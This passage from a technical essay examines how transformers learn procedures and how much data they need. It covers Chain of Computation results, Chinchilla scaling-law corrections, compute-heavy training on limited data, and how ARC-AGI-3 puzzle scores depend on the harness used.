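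For the Tower of Hanoi, an initial version also had to calculate where in memory to store and find each instruction. When Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld 5 per cent of the instructions from training, the model solved an average of 92 per cent of the puzzles with up to 15 disks. Most of its errors came from doing this arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and they disappeared when an exact calculator did it instead. A later version needed no such arithmetic because it kept the instructions in a stack, a memory that gives access only to its top item. It solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks, even though its training data lacked 15 per cent of the instructions.

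A 20-disk solution has 1,048,575 moves but uses only a few hundred different instructions, because each specifies little more than a disk number, the pegs and whether to divide the task further. The model always gives the same answer to the same instruction, so once it answers each of them correctly, it can complete a million moves without a mistake. If its errors were independent, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing.

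The same design also ran depth-first search in new mazes, failing once in 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, which is about 778 times larger, failed every time in the same role, but it had no training on the task and at most one example in its prompt.

The Chain of Computation results show that a small transformer can follow a known procedure reliably for a very long time if another program manages its memory. Byrnes had allowed for such combinations in 2020. But Chain of Computation does not solve the problem of learning to plan in general. Futuhi and Sturtevant wrote the procedures that the networks learned, and the test puzzles were no larger than those in training. A BlocksWorld network failed when given a block with an unfamiliar number, and the maze network could not search open maps, where different routes can lead back to the same place.

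### Running programs

A model that can write and run code does not have to carry out a procedure itself. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi takes only a few lines. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. A computer can list all the moves for 20 disks within seconds, whereas a model would need about ten million tokens to write them out. For this reason, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends that researchers accept different forms of solution, so they can distinguish knowing a method from carrying it out.

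Running code also stops errors from adding up as the puzzle grows. If a program is 100 tokens long and the model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time, the program is correct about 90 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. The model can also test the program on three disks before using it on 20. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite experiments by Malach and colleagues (2026), in which outside tools made transformers much better at handling problems longer than those in their training data.

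The same approach works for tree search. An MCTS program that relies on a language model, as in the chess experiments, has to call the model at every step. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe an alternative by Katz and colleagues (2024), in which the language model writes code that describes the possible states and moves, and a conventional search program uses that code without calling the model again.

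A commenter on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* had already suggested that a model could send difficult calculations to a computer's command line, but was unsure whether GPT-3 could write the necessary code. For multiplication, matrix products and searches with clear rules, using outside programs largely removes the inefficiency of imitating one kind of computation with another. The model still has to describe the problem correctly, choose a suitable method and notice when the result makes no sense. Tools help less with Byrnes's central concern, the search through generative models by which he thinks people understand new things, because no ready-made program exists for it.

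### Notes and new concepts

Byrnes doubts that written notes can replace learning in the weights. In 2020, he imagined a model that develops an idea and writes it down. On the next pass, it might need 30 layers just to understand the idea again, leaving too few to build on it. A commenter asked why GPT-3's other 66 layers would not be enough. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but thought that inventing a new device might take 500 insights, many building on earlier ones.

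Byrnes gives a more detailed version in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a developer removes everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make sense only to a reader who already understands matrices, and the model would have to work through the whole chain of ideas again in every forward pass. Its notes would not help, because they would be just as hard to understand as the textbooks. A person could make progress with the same books because weeks of study would change her brain.

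One commenter replied that a model can also build up understanding outside its weights, because later passes can read the stored activations from earlier tokens. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write an explanation suited to its own early layers. Later passes would then need only a few layers to process the idea and could use the rest to build on it. Reinforcement learning might reward this skill. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could convey eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. Another participant noted that the results of the deepest layers still reach the early ones only through the tokens the model writes.

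Merrill and Sabharwal proved that once a model can write intermediate steps, its number of layers does not limit the total number of consecutive steps it can take. Each pass may need only a few earlier results to take the next small step, so it need not reconstruct a whole subject. Byrnes accepts that a model could simulate a Turing machine this way without understanding what the machine was doing, but considers this unrealistic. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can produce a practical way of learning through notes, which proofs about ideal weights cannot settle.

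Byrnes said that nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment. He pointed instead to the billions of dollars companies spend on training data and to models' trouble with unusual private codebases. The spending is weak evidence, because companies would want good training data even if notes worked well. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, gives more direct support. It reports that learning from the prompt alone usually cannot match the gains from changing a model's parameters. It also says that learning from the prompt is cheaper and faster, and that changing the parameters can make a model forget what it knew.

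A system can also move new material from the prompt into the weights. Another commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. A separate network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. But if such methods can teach a model a whole new subject, he could be wrong about the limits of systems built around transformers even if he is right about notes.

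## How data needs change with model size and training method

Byrnes's other main objection in 2020 was that transformers need too many examples. Larger networks sometimes learned to search graphs from fewer examples, so a developer might hope to save data by building a bigger model. For language models, researchers can estimate that saving with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training data.

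### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other five numbers. Each term stands for a different source of error:

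- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model must train on less data. A model is compute-optimal if it reaches the lowest loss possible for the computation used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount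 of computation.

Their published constants were slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the constants worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's scale. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

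### A model with infinitely many parameters

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) used the scaling law to estimate how much less data a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss if its number of parameters grew without limit. He reports that it would need about a tenth as much data, but he does not show the calculation, which has three steps.

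First, in a compute-optimal model, a small shift of the budget between size and data cannot lower the loss. If N rises by 1 per cent and D falls by 1 per cent, the size term shrinks by about a per cent of its value and the data term grows by about b per cent of its value. These changes must cancel out, so

a × size term = b × data term

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the total loss above E is (1 + b/a) times the data term.

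Second, with infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without changing the loss.

Third, the data term is B/D^b, so it grows by that factor when the amount of data shrinks by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published (a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. With the corrected exponents, it is 2.05^2.73, or about 7.1.

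The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher, Chinchilla and an infinitely large model with the same loss as Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 0.1824 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.1567 |
| Infinitely large | unlimited | 188 billion | 0 | 0.1567 | 0.1567 |

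The saving for Chinchilla is 7.4-fold instead of 7.1-fold because the model is slightly smaller than the formula's optimum.

The saving in data is limited because the size term accounts for only about half of the loss above E. Removing that term lets the data term double without raising the total loss, which cuts the data needed by a factor of about 6.7. Patel concludes that greater size alone cannot explain why people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than language models.

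### How far the formula can be trusted

Patel writes that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of the constants researchers have found, but it doesn't follow from the formula. If a and b were both 0.1, an infinitely large model would need 1,024 times less data.

Other fits give savings of a similar size. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results on a different collection of web text and got 0.3527 for both exponents, which again gives a saving of about 7.1-fold. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula's shape. It adds the size and data terms separately, which implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the formula allows. They propose

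L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

where k is a further constant. With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45, and their formula usually predicted the losses of held-out models more accurately, especially models with unusually large or small amounts of data for their size. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, k was closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the old one.

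The saving from infinitely many parameters depends on the fitted exponents but not on k, because the loss stays the same whenever the sum inside the brackets does. The table shows the approximate saving for both formulas on two sets of training runs.

| Training runs | Formula | a | b | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14-fold |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
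| SK-Grid | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1-fold |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

All of these savings are extrapolations, and they may be unreliable for very large models trained on little text. Five of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation, and Besiroglu and colleagues left all five out of their main fit. An infinitely large model trained on a limited amount of text would have even fewer tokens per parameter, so enlarging a model may save less data than the formula predicts.

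*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the formula also could not accurately describe both small and larger models when they were trained for extremely long periods. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the models used to fit it and the models it has to predict grows.

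Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they needed, so their models saw each example only once. They also trained all their models in essentially the same way. Patel's calculation also assumes both conditions, so it estimates how much data a developer can save by changing only the model's size. A different training method may save more.

### Training on limited data with ample computation

Developers have had little reason to look for such methods because new text was usually cheaper than extra computation, but that may change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for training grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3 per cent.

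Researchers trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text and tried to reach the lowest possible loss, no matter how much computation it took. Their baseline was the usual approach of using a larger model and training it on the same text several times. This helped at first, but with too many passes or parameters, the models began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

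Much stronger regularisation solved this problem. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting such peculiarities, and the form used here, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, roughly following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times as large as the one in the Chinchilla formula, so the constants in a scaling law depend heavily on the training method.

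Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. To predict the next token, an ensemble averages its members' scores. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single infinitely large model. This may be because each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the data.

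To express these gains as data savings, Kim and colleagues estimated how many tokens the baseline would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Models actually trained | Extrapolated to unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularisation, single model | 2.09-fold | 2.29-fold |
| Strong regularisation and ensembles | 3.75-fold | 5.17-fold |

The best trained ensemble had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each. The extrapolated figure for ensembles also assumes an unlimited number of members.

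Multiplying these savings by the sevenfold saving from an infinitely large model would count part of the gain twice, because the baseline already used repeated passes over the data and models far larger than is compute-optimal for 200 million tokens. The total saving over a compute-optimal model that sees its data once is probably greater than 5.17-fold, but Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

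It is also uncertain whether the savings would be as large for the biggest language models, which Patel says train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell at a similar rate for all the methods as the data increased, which suggests a constant saving, but they based each trend on only four amounts of data.

The same approach appeared to save more data in a specialised subject. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, a Meta language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. The table shows its average score on three mathematics tests.

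| Further training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving. Part of it comes from better settings, since smaller batches (fewer examples between weight updates) accounted for 3.9 of the 10 points gained on 4 billion tokens. The run on 73 billion tokens did not use smaller batches. If it had, it might have scored higher, and the saving from repetition and ensembles would then be smaller.

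### Synthetic data and other designs

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can be trained to achieve most of the same improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate synthetic text, then trained one model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

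A model can even benefit from text written by another of the same size. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real text and text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model of the same size. The new model did better than the one that generated the text, and about as well as the predicted limit for one infinitely large model. The generated text adds no new facts, so the gain must come from making better use of the original text. They suggest that the new model combines what the first one learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much as an ensemble does. Keeping the real text in the mixture matters, because other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text.

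The relation between size and data also depends on the type of model. Diffusion language models learn to restore hidden or corrupted tokens in a text, instead of always predicting the next token. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that, for a fixed computing budget, these models should have 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla formula recommends, and correspondingly fewer parameters. This recommendation is about using computation well and does not measure how much such a model could learn from many passes over a small amount of text.

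Looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, do not fit the formula neatly either. The formula uses the number of parameters to measure both the model's size and its computation per token, but looping increases computation without adding parameters.

Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes a more radical change, training an extremely large network with very large steps. He expects the network to perform poorly for most of its training and memorise little, but eventually to find a solution that generalises well from few examples. This is a hypothesis about how to escape the usual scaling law, not an experimental result.

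### Learning from pass-or-fail rewards

A model training on text gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, it may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

The information in such a result depends on how predictable it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, one result carries on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

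This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. By comparison, a loss of 1.97 on text corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits for 10,000 tokens. Most of those bits reflect details that no model could learn to predict, so the difference in useful information is smaller than these figures suggest.

Training also has to identify which part of a long attempt led to the result. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model make several attempts at the same task. GRPO then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, none is above or below average, and the rewards provide nothing to learn from.

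The table shows how quickly the feedback disappears when success is rare. The last two columns give the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure.

| Chance of success per attempt | Information per attempt (bits) | Mixed results among 16 attempts | Mixed results among 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% | 23% |
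| 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 0.002% | 0.03% |

Patel says models typically attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, but gives no source. The number varies with the method and the difficulty of the task. For example, training Yang and colleagues' tree-search network took millions of attempts, even on very small trees.

More attempts help only if the model has a realistic chance of success. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will need 10 billion attempts on average to succeed once. Developers therefore usually begin with a model already trained on text, and often show it worked solutions before reinforcement learning starts. They can also begin with easier tasks, as Yang and colleagues did with shallow trees, or give partial credit for correct steps.

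Patel argues that AI companies pay experts to write so many examples because models need some initial success. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who provide sample solutions, explain their reasoning and write marking criteria. He gives no source for this estimate either, and the need for experts probably varies widely between subjects.

How inefficient reinforcement learning looks depends on what counts as data. A thousand attempts at one mathematics problem take a lot of computation but require only one problem and one way of checking the answer. If a computer can check the answers, the method may need many attempts but few examples made by people. Reinforcement learning becomes much more expensive when an expert has to judge each attempt, or when each attempt is a slow physical experiment.

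### Data efficiency, compute efficiency and recent progress

A method is data-efficient if it needs little training data for a given level of performance, and compute-efficient if it needs few arithmetic operations. Improving one kind of efficiency can worsen the other. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to show what happens when a developer makes a compute-optimal model larger and trains it on just enough data to keep the loss the same.

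| Increase in parameters | Reduction in data | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 100-fold | 5.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3-fold | 160-fold |

Kim and colleagues' ensembles also required a lot of computation. By their rule for setting the number of passes, five models with 1.4 billion parameters would each train on the 200 million tokens 16 times. This takes about 11,000 times as much computation as training one compute-optimal model on a single pass through the same text. That is still less than a two-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the method is practical when data is very limited. A similar increase would be far less practical with trillions of tokens.

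Some improvements save both data and computation, while others save only computation. A training procedure that reaches the same loss in half as many steps, with the same model and the same amount of text per step, halves both. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a small part of the network, which reduces the computation per token but not necessarily the number of tokens the model needs.

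This distinction matters for Patel's claim that language models have improved mainly because companies trained them on more and better data. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. As evidence, he cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by only four months. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they cannot copy its developer's private training methods as easily. If those methods were the main source of progress, Patel argues, competitors would take longer to catch up.

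The short lag is weak evidence, because competitors can also learn from published methods or invent their own. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment written largely with the language model Claude, lists many algorithmic changes that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 described publicly. One is Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights, which according to the comment roughly halves the computation needed.

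The comment also criticises Gundlach and colleagues' attempt to measure algorithmic progress for testing only six changes. One of the researchers replied that their paper covered 2012 to 2023 and deliberately left out later developments such as Muon. The paper therefore cannot establish how much algorithms have contributed to the most recent models.

The comment's main example shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms and data. Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, while using about a tenth of the computation. The commenter attributed this to better methods at DeepMind but could not identify any that explained it. Another participant pointed out that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, as well as a large amount of news. Better data could therefore explain the whole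 difference.

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with old and new methods on both old and new data. Finding that algorithms contributed a lot would not necessarily refute Patel's doubts about data efficiency, since many of the known improvements mainly reduce the computation needed. Kim and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence about data efficiency. They show that ordinary transformers can learn considerably more from the same text when trained on it with more computation.

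## Comparing the data needs of models and people

Kim and colleagues' best training methods let a model learn as much from one token of text as it otherwise would from about four. People appear to need tens of thousands of times less text than language models, so a fourfold improvement leaves most of the difference unexplained.

### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For a child who is awake 15 hours a day, this gives

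2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 197 million words

by the age of 18. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens, the low end of Patel's range for leading models, sees about 50,000 times as much text as the 18-year-old, and one that trains on 100 trillion sees 500,000 times as much. Some words take up more than one token, so the true ratios are slightly lower.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that models receive 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as people. He used older models such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which he said were trained on about 500 billion and a trillion tokens. His estimates for people vary more than tenfold, because some children hear far less speech than others and some adults read a great deal. The table compares his estimates for people with the amounts of training data used for more recent models.

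| Person | Words | Ratio for 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old who hears little speech and does not read (Frank) | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| 18-year-old (Patel) | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week (Frank) | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The count is therefore fairly robust, but it compares learners that learn different things. A large language model learns dozens of languages, along with law, medicine and programming, and no person learns all of that. Part of the extra text is needed for this breadth. The ratio would directly measure sample efficiency only if the model and the person had reached the same level in the same subjects.

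### Evolution

Evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn starts with some built-in structure. Childhood may therefore be more like fine-tuning a trained model than training one from random weights.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold trained weights. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which is one byte for each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs. A base pair has four possible values and needs only two bits, so 750 megabytes would be enough. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his rough figure for a leading model, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or about 17,000 for each bit in the genome.

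This rules out inherited weights, but a learning method needs much less space. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, though finding a rule that short can still take a very long search. The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could store, but not how much trial and error it took to find that information. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and loss functions for the brain's learning. Frank mentions theories that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, which would make everything else quicker to learn.

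Evolution could therefore explain much of the gap. A developer who wants a model to learn as quickly as a child would still have to work out what evolution produced, or find a substitute for it.

### The senses

The word count includes only language, but children also see, hear and touch things. With sensory information included, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which reduces the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times.

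The comparison reverses if visual input is counted. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds, so that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 3 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of training text contain about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received more than ten times as much data as the model. Most of the visual data is repetitive, since one moment usually looks much like the next, and nobody knows how much of it is useful for learning.

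Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Sight supplies most of the brain's sensory data, so people born blind should be far behind if the quantity of data mattered, and they are not. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

The answer is convincing on the quantity of data, but less so against the idea that words need some connection to the world. Nobody has grown up on text alone, and even a blind child can touch a cup, drop it and hear it break.

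### Interaction and the choice of task

Frank also points out that children take part in conversations, often with adults who simplify their speech. A child can ask a question or try out a word and see how people respond, whereas a model in ordinary training processes whatever text comes next.

A learner who can choose its examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner has to find a secret cut-off between 1 and 1,024, and each example consists of a number and whether it lies above the cut-off. A learner who chooses the numbers can halve the range each time and needs ten examples. One who receives random numbers has to see the two on either side of the cut-off, which takes about 1,500 examples on average. Reinforcement learning gives language models some ability to choose what they try.

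A related objection is that language models already predict the next token better than people do, so by that measure it makes little sense to call them the slower learners. People are good at holding a sensible conversation or solving a problem, which a model learns to do largely as a by-product of predicting text. Much of its training goes into details that hardly matter for these skills, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose.

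This objection is sound, but the gap remains, because a developer who wants a useful model still has to supply the text. If the training task is wasteful, though, the same transformer might learn from much less data with a better one. The word count alone therefore doesn't show whether the limit lies in the architecture or in how companies train it.

### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by giving models about as much text as a child receives. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, train a language model on a curated set of 10 million or 100 million words. Frank notes that holding the data constant lets researchers see what difference the method makes.

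The organisers reported that the winning models in the first round did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training their models on easy text before difficult text, but this rarely helped much. In the second round, in 2024, no model trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

The tests focus heavily on grammar. A typical question is whether the model gives a higher probability to "the cats are asleep" than to "the cats is asleep". The results suggest that transformers can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but they do not show that such a model could learn the rules of a new board game, which Frank says even a child who hears relatively little language can do at school. In 2023 he described models trained on human-like amounts of text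 as incoherent and unable to learn from examples in a prompt.

Kim and colleagues' experiments used about as much text as the 18-year-old in Patel's example has encountered. Even counting their nearly fourfold saving in data, the models trained on the equivalent of thousands of times less text than a leading model.

The kind of text may matter too. Frank worries that even the best architecture might fail without coherent dialogue about the here and now. The largest collection of transcribed conversations with children is too small to train a large language model. One alternative is to train small models on simple stories generated by a large model. These small models are surprisingly competent, but the large model was itself trained on an enormous amount of text, so the experiment does not show what a model can learn from only the amount of language a child receives.

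### Learning one more skill

A fairer comparison is between an educated adult and a pretrained model, each learning a new skill. Patel observes that an educated adult does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas companies pay large numbers of experts to teach a pretrained model each new skill. If evolution and childhood correspond to pretraining, they cannot explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data to learn the next skill.

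Patel gives two physical examples. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data, even if all 16 previous years of the teenager's life count as preparation.

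The driving comparison is complicated because the finished network has to run on a computer in the car, which limits its size, and small networks usually need more data than large ones. Byrnes prefers to compare people and algorithms given equal data. He argues that no existing algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, and that companies would already be using one if it existed.

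Patel's examples all involve changing a network's weights. A trained language model can also learn from its prompt, often from very little. Given the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool, it can usually start using the tool straight away. A comparison with an educated adult should therefore include this kind of learning. The most detailed measurements of it come from a set of puzzle games.

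### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The player isn't told the controls or the goal and has to work out both by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

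The score depends on how many actions the player takes on first meeting the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score for a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a cap that allows only a little extra credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the baseline, so a model cannot succeed by trying everything.

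Later levels count for more. In this invented example with five levels, the weight of each level equals its number.

| Level | Human actions | Model actions | Level score (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 |

The weighted average is 29 per cent. The final result is the average over all the games in the test set. The semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for leading models, has 55 games.

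The statement that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline also excludes anyone who gave up on a level, so it describes the more successful players.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can reason for any length of time without penalty, because only actions in the game count toward the score. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, but not how much computation it uses on each piece of experience.

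### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the prompt.

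| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The model's weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what information it can retain during a game. OpenAI had already noticed this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it solved all six levels of one game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

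The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers such settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. But comparing scores across the two harnesses is not fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

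By November 2026, several companies had models close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the newer scores are probably not comparable with 62.7. Smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original set of static puzzles, but only 2.55 on the games.

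With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

### Skill brought from training

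*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable if learning efficiency means how quickly a player learns one new game. But action efficiency doesn't measure how much data the player needed to become a quick learner, and people and models differ in this as much as ever.

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them as, for example, ladders or enemies. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. ARC-AGI-3 avoids familiar symbols but deliberately relies on basic ideas people already have, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and fall.

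It is harder to tell whether developers prepared their models for this particular kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate many similar games and train on them, and says this probably happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour numbering although the prompt did not mention it. The Decoder suggests that targeted training data and reinforcement learning may explain Claude Opus 5's jump, but notes that Anthropic has not given a reason.

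The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, so that a model cannot simply recall a solution. But every game has the same grid, the same few controls and the same kind of levels. Practice with that format could teach a model what to try first, just as experience with video games helps a person.

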